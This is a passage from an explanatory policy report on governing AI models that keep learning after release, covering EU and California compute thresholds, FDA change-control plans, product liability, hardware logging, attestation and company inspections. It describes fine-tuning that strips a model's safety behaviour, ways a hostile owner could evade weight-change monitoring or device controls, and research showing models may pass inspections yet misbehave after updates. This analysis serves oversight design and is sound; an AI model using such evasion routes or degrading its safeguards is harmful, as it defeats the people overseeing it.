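One third of the original model's training compute is a very high threshold for the kinds of change that continual learning is likely to bring. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the training that more than halved Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score took only about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming their examples averaged 200 tokens. Meta had trained the original model on 2 trillion tokens, so a third of its training compute was roughly 70,000 times what the experiment used.

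The European Commission set the compute threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle argue that a modification that used much less compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but it would first have to know about the modification.

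### How SB 53 counts later training

California counts a developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute and has no one-third rule, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Updates alone could therefore take a model past the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then released a new version every five hours and used 10^22 operations on each. The model would reach the threshold after 1,000 releases, or about seven months.

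SB 53 would probably not cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and a fine-tuner normally uses far less. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a derivative of the original if they used less.

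### Duties that continue after release

Developers whose models exceed the thresholds have duties that last as long as the model is in use. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out the EU's version of these duties in the most detail. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

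| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Safety framework every 12 months, and usually a new report on the most capable models every six months | Safety framework every year, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Changes to the model | New risk assessment and report if a change undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | New transparency report with each substantially modified version |
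| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Developers who sign the Code also agree to run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of time or further training. They also agree to monitor the model in use, through methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and logs that protect privacy, and to give outside evaluators access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures.

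These duties suit central learning fairly well. If a deliberate change undermines the earlier risk assessment, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. A developer with a new version every five hours could not reassess each one, but the Code requires a new assessment only when the change is material. Because small updates can add up to a material change, the developer would need to compare each version with the last one it fully assessed.

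With on-device learning, the duty to assess a change before releasing it has little effect, because nobody releases anything when a phone updates its weights overnight. The developer's original decision to let phones learn is easier to regulate. Turning on learning changes what the model can do once it is in use, so a developer that signed the Code would probably have to assess the possible results first. It could do so by simulating a year of learning, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. Samwald and colleagues also ask for safety measures that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer distributes the model.

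SB 53 gives developers more discretion. The largest developers decide in their own published frameworks when a version is modified enough to need a new report. They must also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state, normally every three months, but these cover only their internal use of the models. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes injury or death, but on-device learning built in by the developer would probably not count as unauthorised.

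None of these duties would normally apply to the model on the example device, which is below both compute thresholds.

### High-risk systems that continue to learn

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's use, not its compute, so they could cover a learning component as small as the one on Loihi 2 if it helped a medical device make a diagnosis. Two of the Act's articles deal directly with systems that continue to learn.

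Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring tool picks 100 people to interview, 60 from one town and 40 from another, and half of each group prove suitable. The tool's new training data then contain 30 successes from the first town and 20 from the second. If the tool learns from those totals, it will go on favouring the first town, although people from both did equally well. The provider could make it learn from success rates instead, or keep some interviews for applicants chosen at random.

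Under Article 43, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and another after any substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The provider of the hiring tool might document that learning will adjust the importance of ten listed qualifications, within set limits, and that accuracy will stay above 85% for every group of applicants. Learning within those limits would not require a new assessment. The tool would need one if it began to evaluate applicants by their addresses and no longer met the Act's requirements.

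Such a plan works best for narrow systems. It would be very difficult to write one for a language model that learns from everything its owner types, because nobody can list in advance what the owner will teach it. The rule applies wherever the learning happens, but a provider may not notice when a copy on a customer's computer goes beyond the plan. The Act does require providers to monitor their systems after sale. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would help if the logs recorded weight updates.

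A personal assistant is not automatically a high-risk system, but its provider's description could make it one. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not exclude high-risk uses.

Many robots will come under different rules because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, which already singles out safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

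Mayer Brown mentions no change to Articles 15 or 43, but the delay could leave a gap. A system already in service before the high-risk rules start to apply will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. A learning system might get new weights every night while its design, including its learning procedure, stayed the same. Its provider could argue that the rules never applied to the system.

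### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. It normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is slow for software that improves every few months. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. For AI software, the FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes a process that works roughly as follows:

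1. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from new scanners. It specifies whether all devices will get the same change, and whether a person or the software itself will put the change into effect.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. This covers the new data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass, and how the manufacturer will update devices and inform users.
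3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. If it authorises the device, the plan becomes part of that authorisation.
5. The manufacturer later makes a change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, customers can have it without another application. If the version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan generally need a new application.

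An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and checking image quality. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, nearly three years before Congress wrote such plans into law. The plan let the manufacturer, Caption Health, improve its algorithms centrally and release new versions within agreed limits. There is no sign that copies in clinics learned from the patients they scanned.

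No authorised device seems to contain an AI model that retrains itself in the field. The FDA's guidance allows for one, since a plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ between clinics or patients, but manufacturers appear to have used the plans for updates they make and test themselves. A recent authorisation could have changed this, and readers can check the FDA's current list of AI devices.

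Devices that adapt in simpler ways are already on sale. The iLet, an insulin pump system that the FDA cleared in May 2023, starts with only the user's body weight and then keeps adjusting its doses to their blood sugar. The manufacturer could test the dosing algorithm, including how it adapts, in a clinical trial. A neural network with millions of changing weights would be much harder to test this way.

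### Who is liable when a model drifts?

A company can follow all the rules on changes and still sell a model that later harms someone. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that builds a general model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains the model as a tool for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the tool for some time, and it learns from that use to discriminate illegally against clients, without the agent intending it.

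The insurance agent, the software company and the developer could each arguably be held responsible. The agent's use of the model caused the discrimination, but few insurance agents know how to test a model. The software company chose to adapt the model for an industry with its own risks and regulations. The developer probably knows most about the model, but it supplied one that did not discriminate and may have no access to the agent's copy.

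Wilf-Townsend leaves the question open. The companies that best understand the leading models now also control what they can do, which makes those companies an obvious target for regulation. He expects continual learning to give more of that control to users, who understand the models much less. Someone who deliberately trains a model to break the law is an easier case, although suing them achieves little if nobody can find them or they have no money.

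Where the learning happens should also matter. If the insurance tool runs on the software company's servers, it is reasonable to expect the company to test each version and undo bad updates. If the tool runs on the agent's laptop, the case against the company would depend on earlier choices, such as letting the tool learn without limits or selling it without a built-in test for bias.

The clients may not have to wait for the three to settle this. Anti-discrimination law usually applies to the business that treats its customers unfairly, so clients could often sue the insurer or the agent, who might then try to recover the money from the software company. From December 2027, the EU's high-risk rules will also help in some cases. They cover AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and would require the tool's provider to guard against feedback loops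 that lead to biased decisions.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is stricter about products that learn, but it would not help these clients. It provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and a recital makes clear that discrimination alone is not enough for a claim. The one-third rule does not apply under the directive, because the European Commission limits its guidelines to the AI Act.

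The revised directive would matter more if a household robot learned from its owner to move faster and then injured a visitor. Under the original 1985 directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This defence could work well if the robot learned the dangerous behaviour in the owner's home. The 1985 directive will continue to cover products already on the market by 9 December 2026.

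For newer products, the defence is much weaker. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether the product is defective. The manufacturer also can't use the defence if the defect comes from software within its control. Under one recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on sale, but a substantial modification restarts the period, and under the recitals continuous learning can count as one.

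On-device learning still leaves control open to dispute. A manufacturer that can send software updates to a robot keeps some control over it under the directive, even if the robot trains itself at home. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. That could apply to a shop that retrains robots and sells them, but not to an owner who retrains one for use at home. Someone who publishes a free, open-source model outside commercial activity is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into its robot can be.

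The injured visitor would normally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one seems likely but is excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. But if the robot has kept learning since the accident, its weights have changed, and nobody can test the version involved in the accident unless someone saved a copy.

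## Could devices record or limit what a model learns?

A household robot could save a copy of its weights after each night's learning, which would preserve the evidence that the injured visitor needs. Under other proposals, devices would report how much a model has changed, prove that approved software trained it, or refuse to run unapproved versions.

How well these ideas work depends largely on the owner. A willing owner wants the safeguards, a careless one leaves the default settings alone, and a hostile one tries to defeat them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale for the owners of AI chips. It runs from those who spend little on cheating and fear discovery to those who spend heavily and don't mind being discovered.

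### Two measures for brain-inspired chips

Kashif and colleagues propose two measures to replace FLOP counts on neuromorphic chips. The first, energy per inference, is the energy a chip uses per output. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs with similar accuracy. The chip maker could measure this once for each design, so it would cost little and the chip's owner could not interfere with the measurement.

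But energy per inference doesn't show what a model has learned. On an ordinary chip, a retrained model does the same multiplications as the original, so it uses about the same energy whether it has learned Portuguese or has stopped refusing dangerous requests. On a spiking chip, new weights can change the number of spikes and therefore the energy used, but a busier scene in front of the camera can do the same.

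Kashif and colleagues also suggest building fixed energy limits into chips. In Intel's experiment, each learning update on Loihi 2 took about 0.05 millijoules, so one joule is enough for about 20,000 updates. A limit low enough to prevent learning would probably also stop the chip from doing its job.

Their second measure, the weight-change ratio, does concern learning:

ratio = weights modified in a time window / all weights

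If 2,000 of a chip's one million connections change, the share that changed is 0.2%. According to Kashif and colleagues, many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection, so software only has to count flags. A low, steady share suggests that the model is mostly frozen. A sudden jump suggests that the model is adapting or that someone has tampered with it, and the device could then slow it down or isolate it. The weights would never leave the chip.

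This could be a simple way to alert a careless owner, provided the chip maker builds flags that software can't switch off. But it is a poor measure of risk, because it ignores how much each weight changed and what the weight does. The ratio is 0.002 whether those 2,000 weights each change by 0.0001 or by 1. Intel's system changes only the winning prototype, which has 1,280 of the 384,000 weights, so the ratio for one update is at most 0.0033, whether the robot learns to recognise a mug or to mistake a knife for a spoon.

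For language models, the ratio can also be a poor guide to how much training changes behavior. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly, so even harmless training can raise the ratio close to 100%. An adapter with 15 million weights on a 3-billion-parameter model can't raise it above 0.5%, however much the adapter learns. Guo and colleagues' adapters more than halved a model's safety score without changing any of its original weights.

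A hostile owner who knew the limit could also evade it by training slowly, because the ratio covers only one time window. If a different 2,000 of the model's one million weights changed in each window, all of them would have changed after 500 windows, but the ratio would never have risen above 0.002.

Kashif and colleagues build on *NeuroBench* (2023), a set of standard tests for neuromorphic systems. Its measures of a model's efficiency include the share of weights that are zero and the number of operations per run. Before a regulator could set a limit on the weight-change ratio, researchers would have to find out which ratios correspond to which changes in behaviour.

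### Signed logs and rollback

A device could also keep a log of every version of its model. After each learning session, it would calculate a hash of the weights, a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes. The log entry would contain this hash, the time, the version of the training software, the results of any tests and a hash of the previous entry. If someone altered an old entry, the next one would no longer match it.

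An owner could still rewrite the whole log, so the device has to sign each entry. It can do this in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the processor that other software can't read or alter. The enclave holds a private key for signing, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. If an owner put back last month's log to hide recent learning, the counter would be too high to match it.

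Hashing and signing take little time. In tests of *ExclaveFL* (2024), a system for checking federated learning, a cloud machine took 687 milliseconds to hash one gigabyte and 4 milliseconds to create and sign a report. At that speed, hashing a 30 MB adapter would take about 0.02 seconds, and hashing all 16 GB of the example device's model would take about 11 seconds. A phone might be slower, but these times are short compared with the 80 minutes that the day's learning takes.

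The log records when a model changed, but a hash can't show what the model learned. The device has to save the weights to preserve that information. A year of nightly adapters would take up about 11 GB, which would fit on many phones, while a year of full copies of the 8-billion-parameter model would take up more than 5,800 GB.

Saved versions also make rollback possible. If the model fails a test, the device can reload the last version that passed, or delete the adapter and return to the base model. The owner loses whatever the model learned after the restored version, including the useful parts. Rollback works only as well as the test that triggers it. If a robot has been getting slightly rougher for months before a test catches it, the last approved version may already be too rough.

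Rollback helps willing and careless owners most, since it can run automatically. The device could stop a hostile owner from loading a different version by accepting only weights with the developer's signature. Secure boot already checks computers' start-up software this way. But if the model learns every night, the developer would have to either let the enclave sign new versions or inspect every one.

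### Checking a device from a distance

Remote attestation lets a server check what a device is running. The server sends a random number, and the device's enclave measures the software or model and signs the result along with the number. Because the number is new each time, the device can't reuse an old report. Ordinary phones can do this. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes how Google used Android's version in its federated learning system.

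Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, apply a similar idea to the language model itself. They wanted to help device makers stop resellers and others from replacing a built-in model. Their system hides a watermark in every layer, which the enclave can detect by feeding the layer secret inputs. The enclave checks a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens the model writes. Suppose someone has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers and the enclave checks 4 at a time. The chance that one check misses all the altered layers is:

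(32/36) × (31/35) × (30/34) × (29/33) ≈ 0.61

After ten checks, which takes 1,000 tokens, the chance of missing them every time is 0.61^10, or about 0.7%.

On a small Arm computer running Android, with models of 1 to 15 billion parameters, the checks slowed token generation by 8 to 9% on average and used about 7% more energy. Running the whole model inside the enclave would have made generation about six to seven times slower.

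AttestLLM prevents learning instead of recording it. It blocks the model if anyone adds an adapter, and when the researchers fine-tuned every layer, every layer failed the watermark check. That would suit a regulator who wanted phones to run only frozen models, but a model allowed to learn would need a new watermark after every approved update. A failed check resets the device without restoring an approved version. The design also assumes that the operating system is uncompromised, but a hostile owner may have replaced it.

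Other prototypes check the training. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system designed for military and other critical uses. It records the path the training program takes and checks for tampering with the data, settings or weights. The enclave signs this record, and a server accepts the update only if the record matches the expected process. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, Sentinel slowed the training of small image and text classifiers by 8.7 to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%.

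The same approach works on much weaker hardware. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, used a microcontroller with 256 KB of memory to train a tiny network that forecasts electricity use. Their system, SLAPP, proves that the readings came from the device's own sensor and that the approved program trained on them, without revealing the readings. It lengthened a 23-second training run by about 0.6 seconds, or 2.6%.

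Cheap hardware can therefore prove how it trained a small model, but correct training can still have a harmful result. CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, learned from genuine feedback to refuse less often, while its software worked as designed. SLAPP can prove that a meter recorded high electricity use, but it can't rule out that the owner left a heater on to produce the reading. Neither Sentinel nor SLAPP covers attacks by someone who opens the device and alters the hardware.

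### Locking part of the model

A device could prevent some kinds of learning by locking most of the weights. The enclave would check the base model's signature and let the training software change only an adapter or a top layer. Intel's experiment on Loihi 2 already had this structure. However, a model with most of its weights locked can learn less.

Locks work best when the frozen part determines what the device can do. A robot's object recogniser can keep learning new mugs without becoming able to write malware. A manufacturer could describe such a lock in a planned-change approval, and a careless owner would never notice it. But in a language model, a small adapter can change behaviour on almost any subject, as Guo and colleagues' results show. The device could also limit the direction of each update, as SafeAnchor does, but the developer would first have to work out which directions are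 dangerous.

Owners can also avoid all these controls by running an open-weight model on a computer that doesn't have them. The controls could make misuse harder on phones, robots and medical devices, whose makers decide what software can run. On an ordinary desktop computer, they work only if the owner agrees to them.

### Mechanisms designed for datacenters

Most research on AI oversight in hardware focuses on the chips that train frontier models rather than on consumer devices. O'Gara and colleagues take this approach and suggest that regulators could exempt gaming cards. High-end datacenter AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would affect almost no one else. O'Gara and colleagues discuss four mechanisms: signed reports on a chip's work, checks on how many chips are connected, location checks, and licences that let a chip do a set amount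 of computation before it slows down or stops. They acknowledge that many of these would "no longer be sufficient" if people could train dangerous models on consumer devices.

The example device uses as much computation to learn from a day's text as it does to write 300 replies of 1,000 tokens. A meter that recorded only the total number of operations would therefore give the same reading for a day of learning as for a day of heavy use. Checks on connected chips also don't help when a device learns alone.

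Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The deployable ones include cloud companies' records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls. These mostly depend on large sites or a few suppliers. The table shows five mechanisms that someone might try to use on personal devices.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Likely use on a device that learns |
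|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Near-term with today's enclaves; requires research to resist strong attackers | Checking which software and model are running |
| Proof of training | Requires research | Letting an inspector repeat part of the learning |
| On-chip compute meter | Requires research | Little, because ordinary use looks the same |
| Hardware off-switch | Requires research | Stopping the whole device in an emergency |
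| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative | None for nightly updates |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another 4 years. If work began now, the mechanisms would be in widespread use in the early 2030s.

Proof of training takes less computation to check for small models. The device saves the model's weights at intervals, and an inspector repeats the training between two saved versions to see whether the result matches. Repeating a frontier run would be very expensive, but one H100 could repeat the example device's whole day of learning in about ten seconds. However, the inspector would need a copy of everything the model had learned from, which might include the owner's private messages.

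Security is harder to carry over from datacenters to individual devices. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs companies more than complying and leaves traces that inspectors can find. Even a government could not realistically alter thousands of chips one by one. This is a good argument for datacenters, but someone who wants to train a small model in secret only has to defeat one device and can then copy the weights to others.

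Ansari also warns that enclaves may be less secure on small devices than in datacenters, citing flaws and crashes in enclaves based on Arm's TrustZone, which AttestLLM, Sentinel and SLAPP all rely on. A phone maker can fix such flaws through updates, but many cheap devices are never updated.

A server could handle records from a large number of devices. Sentinel's largest records in these tests were 119 KB, and the server checked each in under 7 milliseconds. If 5.7 million devices each sent one such record every night, the server would receive about 680 GB, and a single processor could check the records in 10 or 11 hours. Training a language model would produce longer records, but a large company could probably handle those too. Getting thousands of manufacturers to fit secure hardware, register its keys and support it for years would be a much bigger job.

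### Memory that is hard to read

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic chips make it harder to monitor or limit what a model learns, because the chips change their weights during use in forms that are difficult to record, freeze or reproduce. This objection is weaker for digital chips such as Loihi 2, which store each weight as an exact number.

Logging and rollback are more difficult with analog memory, which stores a weight as a physical quantity, such as how easily a tiny component conducts electricity. Two readings of the same weight can differ slightly, and the stored value can drift over time. Since the smallest difference produces a new hash, a signed log would show a change even when the model had learned nothing. Rollback would also be inexact, because the chip could not restore the old values precisely.

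An inspector could instead give the chip a fixed set of inputs and check that its answers stay within an agreed margin. This would catch large changes but could miss small ones that keep the answers within the margin. Kashif and colleagues do not measure how serious this problem is, and Ansari does not cover neuromorphic chips systematically.

### What a log reveals about the owner

The main objection to monitoring personal devices is that a record of what a model learned would contain private information about its owner, such as an illness, debts or a divorce discussed in their messages. Anyone who obtained the saved weights could question the model and might recover parts of those messages. The weights may also contain information about people who never agreed to monitoring, such as a doctor's patients or a journalist's sources.

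Even a log without weights reveals information about the phone's owner. Update times show when the phone was charging, which is often when the owner was asleep. A jump in the weight-change ratio might coincide with a new job or a new relationship. If a company or government collected the logs, police, lawyers in civil cases and hackers would have reasons to want them.

Governments could also use the tests to control what people do with their models. A system that can check whether every phone's model refuses to explain nerve agents can also check whether it refuses to help write a protest leaflet. People who worried about this might avoid personal models or switch to devices without monitoring.

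O'Gara and colleagues take such fears seriously, although they write about AI chips that mostly belong to companies. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. A chip that reported what people's personal assistants had learned would probably meet at least as much opposition.

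O'Gara and colleagues suggest a less intrusive design, in which chips enforce agreed rules locally instead of sending data to a regulator. A phone could test its model each night and undo a bad update without reporting it. This would protect careless owners with little loss of privacy, as long as they could find out what the tests were.

Devices could also report only summaries. Google's federated learning system can send phones a task that tests a model instead of training it, and the phones return only the results. With secure aggregation, a developer might learn that 2% of phones had failed a safety test without learning which ones. Like testing a random sample of copies, this would reveal a widespread problem but not an isolated dangerous copy. Differential privacy would make that copy even harder to detect.

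Zero-knowledge proofs could provide more evidence about a single device. They let someone prove a statement, such as that a model trained only on permitted kinds of data, without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that such proofs would supplement enclaves, which can confirm which code and settings a device used but give weaker evidence about the updates and data. Ansari reports an earlier judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for large training runs. A phone's training run is far smaller, but the phone also has much less computing power and battery to spare. Someone also has to decide in advance what the device must prove, so an unexpected danger could go unnoticed.

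Ansari concludes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension". How much privacy people should give up may depend on the device. A robot that can injure someone could keep an encrypted log at home, which investigators could open only after an accident and with the owner's consent or a court order. For a phone assistant, local tests and anonymous totals would catch many accidental failures. A regulator would need identifiable reports from millions of innocent people to find the one owner who has deliberately trained a dangerous model, and that owner could still use a computer that sends no reports.

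## Could regulators oversee companies, uses and harms instead?

Regulators can regulate AI without knowing what every device has learned. They supervise banks without reading every loan agreement, and fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster used. Several proposals would apply the same approach to AI that keeps learning, by inspecting companies, limiting how a base model may learn, or holding people responsible for what they do with the AI.

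How well each proposal works depends on who controls the learning. In central continual learning, a company updates the model on its own servers, as Cursor does. In a managed product, such as a phone or household robot, the model learns on the owner's device, but the manufacturer controls the software. An owner who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls both the device and the software, and no one else has to know what the model learns.

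### Inspections at regular intervals

Pre-deployment evaluation relies on a gap between the end of training and the start of use. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that this gap will no longer be meaningful once a company updates its base model every day from millions of users' sessions. If governments want to evaluate safety at all, he thinks monthly or quarterly risk inspections of model providers would make more sense.

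Patel also expects companies to feel pressure to release models sooner. He says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning, and a competitor with a weaker model could have used the time to catch up. Inspections on fixed dates would go ahead no matter how early a company released its model.

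METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already tried something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It designed the process to repeat periodically, whether or not anyone had released a new model, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

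The pilot was voluntary, which limited it. A company could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also remove confidential details from the public report, and METR disclosed these omissions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. A regulator with a legal right to inspect would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

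Even compulsory inspections would leave long gaps. At one release every five hours, Cursor would put out about 440 versions between quarterly inspections and nearly 150 between monthly ones. If a model became dangerous at a random moment and the next inspection always detected it, people would have used the dangerous model for an average of about 45 days under quarterly inspections, or 15 days under monthly ones. Inspectors could use saved versions to find out when the model changed, but by then it might already have caused harm.

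A model could also pass an inspection and misbehave soon afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows, mathematically and in experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will still behave as intended after an update. Passing an inspection would therefore be weak evidence about updated versions of the model. Inspectors would learn more if they also ran the learning procedure forward, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

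Overseeing companies, uses and harms would take more work, and evaluators are already short of time, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Governments may also lack the expertise. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces an argument by Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards.

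One response is to give the job to a specialised body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. The proposal was based on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. In the version Lawfare describes, the regulator's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government agency and then to the federal courts.

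Critics worry that the industry would control such a body. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, Graham Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulation can play only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight.

### The case for waiting

Patel goes further, arguing that it would be a mistake to write any safety regime into law now. He says nobody knows what AI will look like in a year, let alone in ten, so legislators might entrench an outdated approach that does more harm than good. The prospect of continual learning is only one of his reasons.

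Dean Ball, the policy analyst who criticised compute thresholds, has a similar concern. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, he argues that early rules are hard to change later and could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. But he supports California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, which he opposed.

Waiting also has risks. ARI, an American advocacy group that favours AI regulation, reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that over two years each of the three leading developers abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments, and no outside standard prevented this. The lack of a federal law also doesn't leave companies free to act. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Goemans and colleagues add that if governments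 wait until model-level governance has clearly failed, they will have nothing ready to replace it.

Legislators can also write rules that are easy to revise. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That definition changes as those models improve, even while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. The Center wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a capability-based US definition that can change over time. Ball has proposed that private bodies oversee AI companies under government licences, with scheduled reviews of each licence. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on LessWrong, he intends this arrangement to be temporary.

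Patel's argument is strongest against laws that depend on one technical detail, such as a test at the moment of release. It is weaker against duties that make sense for almost any learning system, such as reporting serious incidents, keeping earlier versions and admitting inspectors. His own quarterly inspections would probably need a law imposing such duties, unless companies continued to volunteer.

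### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose that regulators supervise large AI developers as organisations instead of relying on compute thresholds. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

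Continual learning is part of the argument for a spending threshold. If a model learns while people use it, a regulator who counts training compute has to decide whether to count the compute used to run it too. Counting all of it would bring many ordinary models under regulation. Counting only some of it would require a legal boundary between training and use, which may be hard to draw in practice. A spending threshold avoids the problem because accountants don't need to know which operations changed the weights.

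Ball and Ramakrishnan would also separate reporting from the release of new models, so nobody would have to decide whether each update had produced a new model. A company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and on how it had looked for them. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially.

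They compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. Regulators can approve each drug because a drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Continual learning makes AI more like banking in this respect, because the product can change every day.

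Supervising the company would also cover dangers that tests of a single model miss. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm. Two models could be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent and a weaker model trained on secret data about biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. The most lenient would only require companies to disclose information. Stricter rules might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or even operating licences and continuous inspections like those for nuclear power plants.

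A spending threshold would cover some small models that compute thresholds leave out. At the rental price used earlier, the 8-billion-parameter model on the example device would cost about $1.7 million to pre-train. A start-up that built nothing else would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. But if a large developer released the same model, the developer's duties would cover it.

SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It has a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold, and many of its requirements concern how a company manages risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed law like this could be a sensible intermediate step.

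A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers.

Wilf-Townsend raises a more serious difficulty. Rules for companies mostly govern how developers build and test a model, and good conduct at that stage may no longer prevent harm if users make important changes afterwards. In his insurance example, the developer could meet every requirement and the agent's copy could still learn to discriminate. He sees plenty of other reasons to support entity-based regulation, but expects continual learning to weaken it.

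This objection applies least to central learning, where users supply data but the company makes each update. With a managed product, the manufacturer doesn't make the updates, but it chooses the learning method, limits and default settings, and a regulator can examine those choices. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the owner can replace the method, limits and settings.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that rules for the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became very dangerous, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. Strict controls on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing can protect established companies from competitors, and that internal safety procedures can become box-ticking.

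### Duties on how a base model may learn

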